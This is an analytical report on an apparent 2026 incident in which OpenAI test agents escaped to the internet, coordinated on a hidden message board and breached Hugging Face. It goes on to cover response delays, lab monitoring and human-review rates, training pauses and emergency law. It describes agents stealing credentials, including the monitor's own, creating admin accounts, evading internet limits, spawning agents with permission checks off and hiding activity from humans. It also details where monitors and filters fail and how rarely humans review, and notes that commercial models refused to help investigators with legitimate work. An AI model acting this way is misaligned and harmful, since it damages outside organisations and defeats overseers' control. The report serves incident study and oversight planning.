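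| 11–13 July | Operated inside Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
| 16 July | Still had access to OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Took control of more OpenAI machines | OpenAI got a third alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach |
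| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its part in it |

The internal team made its observation more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, but the work continued. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI conference talk, the company began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June. OpenAI says the agents that later set up the July board had been through training while the earlier board and the route to the internet were available. In its own review, OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply in one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. A response within about two weeks of the May observation might therefore have changed what that model learned.

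Responders got further with the June alert. They traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and worked out that the agents were using the software store both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They understood much of the event but still made the wrong decision. One likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert that would cause alarm elsewhere can look like a sign that the test is working.

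In July, staff found that someone had taken over the store. They shut it down the same day, repaired it and reported the flaw to the store's maker. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier, or see why it mattered that agents were talking to one another. So they restarted the tests after the repair. The rebuilt store came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later.

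27 June was a Saturday, and the alerts on 5 and 19 July came on Sundays. Fewer people are usually around at weekends to question a decision, though there is no evidence that this affected any of the decisions made.

### From the first action to wide control

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions recovered from the attack. The first was at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, just under 108 hours later. The average rate was therefore

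17,600 / 108 ≈ 163 actions per hour

or about one every 22 seconds. The rate varied a great deal, as the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show.

| Day | Recovered actions | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 176 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 47 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 162 |
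| Monday 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 |

The agents took more than three days to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's production systems. They first obtained internal information there at 04:38 on Saturday and ran their first command at 16:07. By 19:53 they had spread to 11 machines. OpenAI says they gained administrator-level control across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after that first command.

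The two companies' timelines don't match exactly. In Hugging Face's timeline, as noze summarises it, the agents gained administrator rights over several groups of machines at 22:43 on Saturday, less than seven hours after the first command. OpenAI describes the agents' access around midnight as read-only and measures the time until early Sunday, when they showed that they could also make changes. The shorter time is relevant to the risk of stolen data, and the longer one to the risk of sabotage.

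At the average rate, the agents would take about 2,100 actions in 13 hours. An analyst who spent a minute reading each one would need 35 hours, or twice that at Saturday's peak rate. Three analysts could keep up with the average rate and six with the peak, if they already knew which events belonged to the attack.

But no single agent had to be fast to produce these numbers. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Saturday's actions average 11 per attacking agent, or about one every two hours. The true figure must be higher, because Hugging Face recovered most of the actions from logs on a single outside machine and can't have found them all. Even ten times as many would mean only one action per agent every 13 minutes, which would be slow for a person at a keyboard. The agents may have done a lot of thinking between actions,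 but we can't tell how fast they thought from the count, which measures only throughput.

A human group could have matched it. One person taking an action every two minutes, eight hours a day, would need about 73 working days to take 17,600 actions, and sixteen people would need about four and a half days. Few criminals have sixteen skilled hackers to assign to one target, while OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in these tests without intending to attack anybody.

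Having so many agents also helped them share what they found. Within a few hours of the first message on the July board, more than 50 agents had joined and exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that risked their own chances on the test but gave the others useful information. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), none of the agents told a human what was happening.

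### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's own AI helped detect the attack, though the later timeline suggests the detection was only partly successful. The company uses a language model to sort through security signals, and connecting several of them exposed the break-in. According to noze, several security systems had detected something, but nobody had set the resulting alerts to a high enough priority. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that the AI system connected the signals but the alert didn't reach the on-call team.

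The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, most of it over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests much of the delay came between when a computer detected the attack and when a person heard about it.

Tech Trenches reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack on 16 July, but Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives 13 July. The earlier date fits much better, because the last recovered action came on the 13th and the public announcement was on the 16th.

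The attack may already have been slowing before the defenders cut off access. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't establish. Cutting off access ended what remained of the attack, but the defenders may have been lucky that so many agents had already stopped.

Understanding the attack was harder than noticing it. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes Hugging Face's explanation that most of the actions went nowhere and that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failures. The security training organisation SANS points out that each early probe looked too minor to report to anyone senior. The records were also full of the agents' musings and test code that looked like malicious software.

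Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and it estimates that this took hours instead of days. It first lost some time because the commercial models it tried refused to help. The evidence consisted of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

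Even then, the first public account was incomplete. The detailed timeline came two weeks after the attack ended, and Hugging Face later corrected parts of it, including how long the agents had been inside. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues came out more than six weeks after the attack ended. They had about 1,300 very long records and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. People stopped the attack long before they understood it, as they had with the market crash of 2010.

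### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

OpenAI's third alert is the only case here with times to the minute for both the alert and the response. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, just after 5 a.m. in California.

| Time on 19 July | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert | |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
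| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying machine | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the task the test had set | 5 hours 31 minutes |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool itself. People had at most 2 hours 40 minutes after the alert to prevent that theft, but the response took twice as long. OpenAI hasn't published how long noticing, understanding and deciding each took.

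The theft was partly reversible, because a company can replace a stolen password and OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems, but the cleanup took time. Staff deleted the new administrator account about eight hours after an agent created it. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but on 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too.

The two companies took another day to work out that they had the same problem. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. Three days later, it asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that its investigators had found among the agents' files. According to Willison, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI machine during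 its investigation.

For a week after the attack ended, the victim didn't know who had attacked it. Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A government under that pressure might not have waited a week for someone to compare credentials.

### Speed, numbers or missed warnings

Both companies stress machine speed in their accounts, and it did matter at Hugging Face. The agents took less than 13 hours to gain wide control there, and their last recorded action came about 46 hours after their first command. If they had worked a quarter as fast and everything else had stayed the same, Hugging Face would have cut them off before they gained wide control.

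Hugging Face was also fortunate that the agents, which had control for at least 33 hours, did not use it to destroy the company's systems. Tech Trenches reports that an agent tested destructive commands in a mode that only checks whether they would work, and Axios describes one that declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks". Hugging Face found that the agents had copied private data and source code but had not altered any software that it shipped to users. An attacker that wanted to destroy the systems could have done so on Sunday morning, more than a day before anyone cut off access.

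Hugging Face attributes the agents' success more to the number of paths they tried, and judged that a capable human attacker could have found the same familiar weaknesses. noze thinks the most serious step came from an ordinary configuration mistake. This counts against the idea that the agents were unstoppable, although making many attempts does help find an ordinary mistake among thousands of settings.

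The agents' speed explains very little of what went wrong at OpenAI. People there received the June alert two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and the July alert more than five days before. They would have let the run continue even if the agents had worked at a tenth of the speed. Missed warnings were the most important cause overall, because acting on one of them could have prevented everything that followed, including Hugging Face's failure to respond in time.

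Stopping the one run in June would probably not have been enough. In July, OpenAI responded firmly to a warning, but its repair lasted less than two days because the agents found a new flaw. The company would have had to stop the whole class of tests until it had rebuilt the environment around them. That would have been a major step to take over what may have looked like a test working as intended.

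OpenAI now says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, but two weeks before the breach, an alert had reached staff who could have acted on it.

### How long other incidents stayed hidden

After the Hugging Face case, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Tech Trenches reports that the company found three in which a model had reached the open internet and compromised a real organisation. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the earliest incident was in April and Anthropic disclosed all three on 30 July, so the earliest could have stayed hidden for more than three months.

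*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an earlier case, in which a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and, at its peak, often sent several requests per second. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

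Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and warned the victims. It told the public on 13 November. The attackers' decisions must have slowed the work a little. The model's reports also sometimes included credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

| Incident | When it happened | Discovery | Disclosure | Event to disclosure |
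|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, seen by the victim | From 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face breach, seen by OpenAI | From 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| Anthropic's test incidents | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | Up to 3–4 months |
| Espionage with Claude Code | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September | 13 November | At least 2 months |

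The delays have different causes. OpenAI took nine days to discover its role and disclosed it a day later. Anthropic found the espionage campaign while it was under way and warned the affected organisations, but waited about two months to publish. A long wait before publication can be harmless to people who have already been warned privately, but it does more harm to organisations that might be targeted next and don't know what to look for.

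The security site ZeroHunt describes a much faster intrusion by an AI agent in 2026. The whole attack took less than an hour, and the agent read stored secrets 12 times in 22 seconds. The victim's systems logged each read, but ZeroHunt argues that people typically find such logs afterwards, and that any response that waited for a person to look at an alert would have come too late. This is a single account from a site with an interest in alarming its readers, so it is weaker evidence than the Hugging Face case, where the victim, developer and outside investigators broadly agree.

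### Human intruders are getting faster too

Security companies have timed human-run intrusions for years. CrowdStrike publishes an average "breakout time" for criminal groups, the time between breaking into one machine and moving to another in the same network.

| Year | Average breakout time |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes |
| 2022 | 84 minutes |
| 2023 | 62 minutes |
| 2024 | 48 minutes |
| 2025 | 29 minutes |

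The fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds. The agents at Hugging Face took up to 3 hours 46 minutes to get from their first command to 11 machines, nearly eight times the criminals' average. The most famous machine-speed attack of 2026 was therefore probably slower at this step than an ordinary intrusion by people with good tools. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and the agents were exploring a system nobody had prepared them for, while a criminal gang may have used the same routine on dozens of victims.

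Attackers have also become quicker to use newly published software flaws. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. Organisations, meanwhile, have become slower to fix flaws. Tech Trenches cites a 2026 report by the telecoms company Verizon, which put the median time to fix a flaw at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. The share of flaws that organisations had fully fixed, among those on a US government list of flaws known to have been attacked, fell from 38% to 26%.

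Subtracting five days from 43 would suggest that a typical organisation stays exposed for more than five weeks. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures cover different flaws and different years, and one is an average while the other is a median. If the gap is that long, the speed of an individual attack hardly matters, since an intruder who takes a whole day instead of 29 minutes still has weeks in which to attack.

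AI's share of these changes is uncertain. Breakout times fell by more than a third between 2021 and 2023, and the time to exploit a flaw fell by more than 90% over its whole series, before AI agents could do much hacking by themselves. Better tools, stolen passwords for sale and more specialised criminal groups are possible explanations. The 2025 fall in breakout time was the steepest in the table, which is consistent with a contribution from AI but doesn't establish one. Tech Trenches notes that Mandiant concluded 2025 was not the year when breaches came directly from AI.

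All these companies except Verizon mainly sell protection against the attacks they measure, and Verizon sells security services too. This gives them a reason to put the 27 seconds in the headline, though it doesn't make the figures false. Their samples also include only attacks that they or their partners happened to see.

### The incidents nobody has found

The record of AI agent incidents has the same weakness in a worse form, because it includes only discovered cases. Suppose half of intrusions by agents are noisy and half are quiet, and defenders find 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. Out of 100 intrusions, the record would contain 45 noisy and five quiet, and a reader would conclude that intrusions by agents are nearly always noisy.

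The known delays are biased in both directions. An undiscovered incident has no discovery time, so it can't raise the average, however long it has lasted, while incidents in which a supervisor stops the agent within a minute are rarely reported. Hugging Face's controls refused 84 attempts on its stores of credentials and keys, Dubach notes, and those refusals are public only because the rest of the attack succeeded.

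Which incidents get timed also depends on who has reason to investigate and publish. Most of the best timelines come from AI companies' own tests, where investigators can read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. A criminal who uses an agent doesn't publish its logs, and a firm whose agent quietly copied the wrong files may never check. The tests are also unusual because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and set some tasks that were probably impossible.

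Anthropic's search is one of the few cases where the total number of runs is known. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Even that rate could be a concern for a large AI company, given how many runs it makes. The rate can't be applied to everyday use, where agents have different tasks and safeguards, and it includes only the incidents the search could recognise. Without the search, two of the three organisations might still not know that anything had happened.

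## How quickly companies and governments notice, decide and act

Anthropic's search of its own test runs was quick once it began. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the company started on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It published the results a week later. Anthropic already had the records of the earliest incident, from April, and could probably have found it in May, but it had no reason to look yet.

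How quickly AI companies and governments can respond to an incident depends partly on conditions in place before it begins, including how much staff can read, who may order a halt and how long it takes to pass a law. These delays range from minutes to years.

### How much people at AI companies review

Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research, including checking and decision-making, to AI agents. They estimate that people at leading AI companies review less than 0.01% of what the companies' own agents do.

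In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. In its August risk report, it said that people review about 50 a week. People therefore review about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. These ratios are rough because the two documents cover different periods.

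The OpenAI figure comes from a company disclosure in March. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding sessions over five months and passed about 1,000 of them to people. That is between 0.001% and 0.01% of the sessions, or about 46 a week, which is close to Anthropic's 50. Many of the 1,000 were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff.

Anthropic can't realistically have people read every transcript. If each took five minutes, it would need about 200 full-time reviewers for the flagged transcripts and more than 100,000 for the rest.

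Pistillo and colleagues worry most about a sudden surge. They imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company where people can process 50 a week. Clearing the backlog would take

5,000 / 50 = 100 weeks

or almost two years, while the agents kept working.

This example is less alarming than it looks, because Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags in an ordinary week and automatic filtering reduces them to about 50. Another 5,000 flags of the usual kind would add two or three transcripts for people to review. Review would take 100 weeks only if all 5,000 passed the filter and the company assigned nobody else to help. People now review about 50 transcripts a week, but they may be able to review many more. A hundred employees who each read 50 a day would finish all 5,000 in one day. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency, but doubt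 that this would be enough in a severe one.

The usual delay before a transcript is reviewed may matter more than a hypothetical backlog of reviews. Anthropic says that reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than five days from the first recovered action to the last, so a similar attack could end before a review took place.

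### When a small sample is enough

An AI company can reasonably let software discard obvious false alarms, much as banks look for fraud without having someone read every card payment. Whether 50 transcripts are enough depends on what the software discards.

If 20 of the week's 100,000 flags are serious, a filter that keeps 95% of serious cases passes 19 to the reviewers, and one that keeps half passes ten. Reviewers with the worse filter would still find ten serious cases in their 50 transcripts and might think the system was working well. Reading a random 1,000 of the discarded flags would give them only about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten missed cases.

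Planting known cases is a much better test. If a company plants 100 dangerous transcripts and 95 reach the reviewers, it has a fair estimate of how often the filter fails and can then count how many of the 95 the reviewers recognise. Pistillo and colleagues propose such tests and point out that US airports already project images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Apollo might gain business if such tests became standard, but Anthropic has acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of this human review.

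The filter also has to receive the relevant transcripts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, says that one monitor of internal traffic reads all the reasoning from common types of agent, while another reads 25% of the important actions by common coding agents. Monitors sample 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI all happened in this last category.

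If a monitor samples each transcript independently with a probability of 0.2%, it has about an 18% chance of sampling any of the transcripts from an incident that spans 100 of them, and about an 86% chance if the incident spans 1,000. It may therefore catch a large swarm of agents, but it will usually miss a single agent that does something terrible once.

Some activity wasn't monitored at all. An Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People found out when they noticed the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

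A broken filter can also go unnoticed, because a lack of alerts may look like a lack of misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled a filter for dangerous biology and stopped the system from recording what the filter would have flagged. The setting stayed on for eleven months, and for most of that time nobody noticed that the alerts had stopped. A model that Anthropic later used to check the chats found no evidence of worrying misuse. This filter was separate from the monitors for agents, but those could fail in the same way.

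Finally, something has to stop dangerous actions before anyone reads the transcripts. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic says it screens every action by agents on its main internal platform before the agent can take it. In August 2026, the check made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions. If such a check catches the irreversible actions, a reviewer can be days late without harm. Pistillo and colleagues object that these checks generally block only individual actions, so an agent can keep searching for another way.

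Having people review only a small sample is therefore defensible if the company tests the whole process with planted cases, monitors all the relevant activity, notices if flags stop arriving and blocks irreversible actions immediately. Of these four safeguards, Anthropic has made the most progress on blocking. Its published figures don't show that 50 reviews a week are too few, but they give outsiders little reason to think that 50 are enough.

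### Twice as much code to review

People also review the finished work, and there is more of it. In a study of 802 developers (He et al., 2026), output doubled while the team accepted about the same share of proposed changes and later reversed about the same share of those it had accepted.

Suppose a team used to accept 100 changes a month and later reverse two of them. Now its output has doubled, and it accepts 200 and reverses four. If the reviewers work the same hours as before, they spend half as long on each change.

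These rates may have stayed flat because quality held up and reviewers coped. They would also stay flat if reviewers had started to skim and nobody had noticed the additional mistakes yet, because a team reverses a change only after somebody finds a problem with it. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people missed most of the errors that the automatic test didn't catch. The study by He and colleagues is good evidence against an immediate collapse in code quality, but weaker evidence about rare, hidden or deliberate faults.

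### Decisions to stop

In September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

Noticing therefore took at most 18 minutes out of about 2 hours 48 minutes. An instant alarm would have shortened the total by only about 9%, because understanding, deciding and acting took nearly all the time.

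This was faster than in July, when OpenAI took more than five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its tests, but two cases aren't enough to establish a trend. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's documents that staff should dismiss an alert or pause the activity within 30 minutes. Even the faster response took about five times that long.

The companies also halted much larger pieces of work in 2026. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well.

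| Date in 2026 | Company | What it halted | When or on what condition it would resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | Once the work met them |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | After two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
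| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | External hacking tests and riskier training environments | After several weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | The run whose agent had contacted the chatbot | None given |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Once it was confident in new safeguards |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None given |

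None of these decisions required a regulator's order or a competitor's consent. Within a company, who can order a stop depends on what would be stopped. Technical staff can end a single run. Pistillo and colleagues report that senior people and bodies, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, make the major decisions to proceed or halt. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release. It is unclear which decisions the companies have committed to leave to humans. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions", but did not specify them.

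Larger halts also took longer. After the agent contacted the chatbot, OpenAI ended one run within hours but took up to five days to announce the wider pause. More people presumably had to agree, and more money was at stake. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place among the leaders without making the world safer. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. An executive with such commitments may reasonably want more evidence before stopping everything, but gathering it delays the response.

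Formal authority may also give people less control than it seems to. In an Anthropic trial described by Pistillo and colleagues, 86% of the time people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway. Still, if an agent prepares the case for continuing a training run, the executive who signs it may have little influence over the decision.

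### Seven years for a law and two days for a bank

The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to become law, and some of its duties will take another four to apply.

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators agree on its main content | 2 years 7 months |
| 1 August 2024 | The law enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
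| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses of AI begin | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties begins | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products | 7 years 3 months |

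The last two dates were postponed from August 2026 and August 2027 because the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* predicted in 2025 that the law would be difficult to amend. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and The National Law Review reported that it entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later and six days before the first original deadline. The EU can evidently act faster when a deadline is near and many companies want the change.

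Sixteen months is a long postponement for this technology, because METR's time horizon for leading models has recently been doubling about every four months. If that continued, the horizon would become 16 times longer between the old and new dates for hiring systems.

Governments can be much quicker to adopt AI than to regulate it. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* describes a Pentagon directive from January 2026 that requires the US military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

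Governments also act quickly in banking crises. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on Friday 10 March. On Sunday evening, the US government announced that it would protect all deposits, including those above the usual insurance limit.

A 1991 law made that weekend decision possible. It allows the government to exceed the normal limits if two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the deposit insurer's board agree, and the treasury secretary approves after consulting the president. The law had already settled who could make the decision, so officials could focus on whether the emergency was serious enough.

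The rescue came quickly, after slow supervision. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, and that supervisors hadn't done enough to make it fix its problems. The authorities also benefited from a weekend, when banks and markets are closed, whereas AI agents keep working through weekends.

Governments take longer to act in an emergency when they don't already have the authority, but they can still act quickly. In September 2008, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. Congress passed a law 13 days later, after rejecting an earlier version. The Treasury's draft would have prevented courts from reviewing its decisions. The delay was worthwhile because Congress removed that clause and added outside oversight.

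### Planning for an AI emergency

Governments have little experience with AI systems that escape human control, whereas bank regulators can study decades of bank failures. Government plans for responding to such AI systems are at an early stage.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani and colleagues, divides the response into detecting an incident, escalating it to the right people, and containing it and limiting the damage. It recommends that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control, because officials can't trigger a plan until they recognise the event it covers.

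In a 2025 RAND paper, Michael Vermeer considered last resorts against an AI system that had spread around the world. These included shutting down the internet, exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, and releasing other software to hunt the system down. He found serious problems with all of them. Governments should therefore try to respond long before they need such measures.

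Some American legislators want officials to be better equipped for AI emergencies. A Senate bill introduced on 29 September 2025 would have the Department of Energy develop containment protocols and contingency plans. Two House bills introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, would give emergency powers to the commerce and homeland security secretaries. In November, Pistillo and colleagues still described all three as proposals. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in Europe, a group of economists, former policymakers and AI researchers published a strategy in September 2026 that made resilience to AI crises one of five urgent objectives, which is still well short of an operational plan.

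An AI emergency could also begin in one country and look like an attack from another. On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Axios reported that the two countries had also agreed to a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the next day used a different name for the dialogue, a small difference, but one that suggests the two sides had more to settle.

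An AI channel could save a lot of time. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries had a direct line working ten months after the crisis. But a channel only helps if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call with its defence minister. An AI channel also needs technical staff on both sides who can say within minutes whether the agents are theirs. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed several days to work that out, even though they were already in contact.

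### Slow by design or slow for lack of preparation

Some delay is useful. Enow argues that democratic debate often reveals risks that people would miss in a rushed decision. She writes as a student of public policy and offers examples rather than a systematic comparison, but the history of the AI Act partly supports her. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, partly because ChatGPT had come out since the proposal, so a faster EU might have passed a law that didn't cover the most important systems.

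Some delays are worth keeping. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's observation that even self-improving AI can't make elections happen sooner than a constitution allows. People accept a law partly because they had a chance to object to it, so a government that skipped this step to keep up with AI would lose some of the public consent it was trying to protect.

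Other delays, such as the three months Anthropic went without noticing an incident, are not meant to give people time to reflect. People outside the companies have even less information. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says public knowledge of how far AI research has been automated depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Pistillo and colleagues add that most of the decisive evidence in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was redacted. A government that learns about an incident from a company's blog post has already lost days before its ministers can meet.

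The value of deliberation explains slow lawmaking reasonably well, but lack of preparation better explains slow emergency responses. A permanent rule for thousands of companies is hard to correct, so a year of argument may be worth it. Pausing a training run for a day is usually cheap and reversible, and officials or managers don't need a year to discuss it if a legislature or board has already decided who may order the pause and on what evidence. The Silicon Valley Bank rescue required both the argument about emergency powers in 1991 and the decision to use them in 2023.

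Preparation has limits. OpenAI already had the authority to stop its hacking test when it let the test continue after the June alert. More information or a lower threshold for pausing might have changed that decision, but a lower threshold would also have interrupted many harmless tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that self-improving AI could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Institutions that prepare in time will still have to accept some unnecessary pauses and let the people who order them keep their jobs.

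## Measures meant to keep people in control of faster systems

Requiring a person to approve an action before it happens seems an obvious way to deal with machine speed, because the system has to wait for the person. The law requires such approval less often than one might expect.

### What laws and pledges require

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight as of July 2026. Makers of high-risk systems must enable supervisors to spot unexpected behaviour, override an output and press a button that halts the system in a safe state. These powers put a person on the loop. Only one paragraph puts people in the loop, by requiring two competent people to each confirm a remote identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

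These duties won't apply before December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect. A likely weakness, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, is that makers must design for oversight but the Act doesn't clearly oblige their customers to carry it out. Makers must also help supervisors stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that the focus on makers neglects causes of the bias in a system's design and setting. Awareness may not help much. The students in Skitka's flight simulation had learned to trust their gauges but often followed the computer anyway.

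*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American rule on autonomous weapons, requires that they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the words of the Department of Defense's announcement of the current version. A person need not approve every shot. According to War on the Rocks, the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and the important human judgement may come before anyone deploys the weapon. A commander can decide where, when and against what a weapon may operate, and then let it act at its own speed.

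The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days of 5 June and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern that a rapid update could shorten testing and limit the judgement of commanders and operators. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee wants to write the phrase about human judgement into law. This would make the phrase harder to remove but would not make it more precise.

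Someone also has to apply the rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that a congressional watchdog surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

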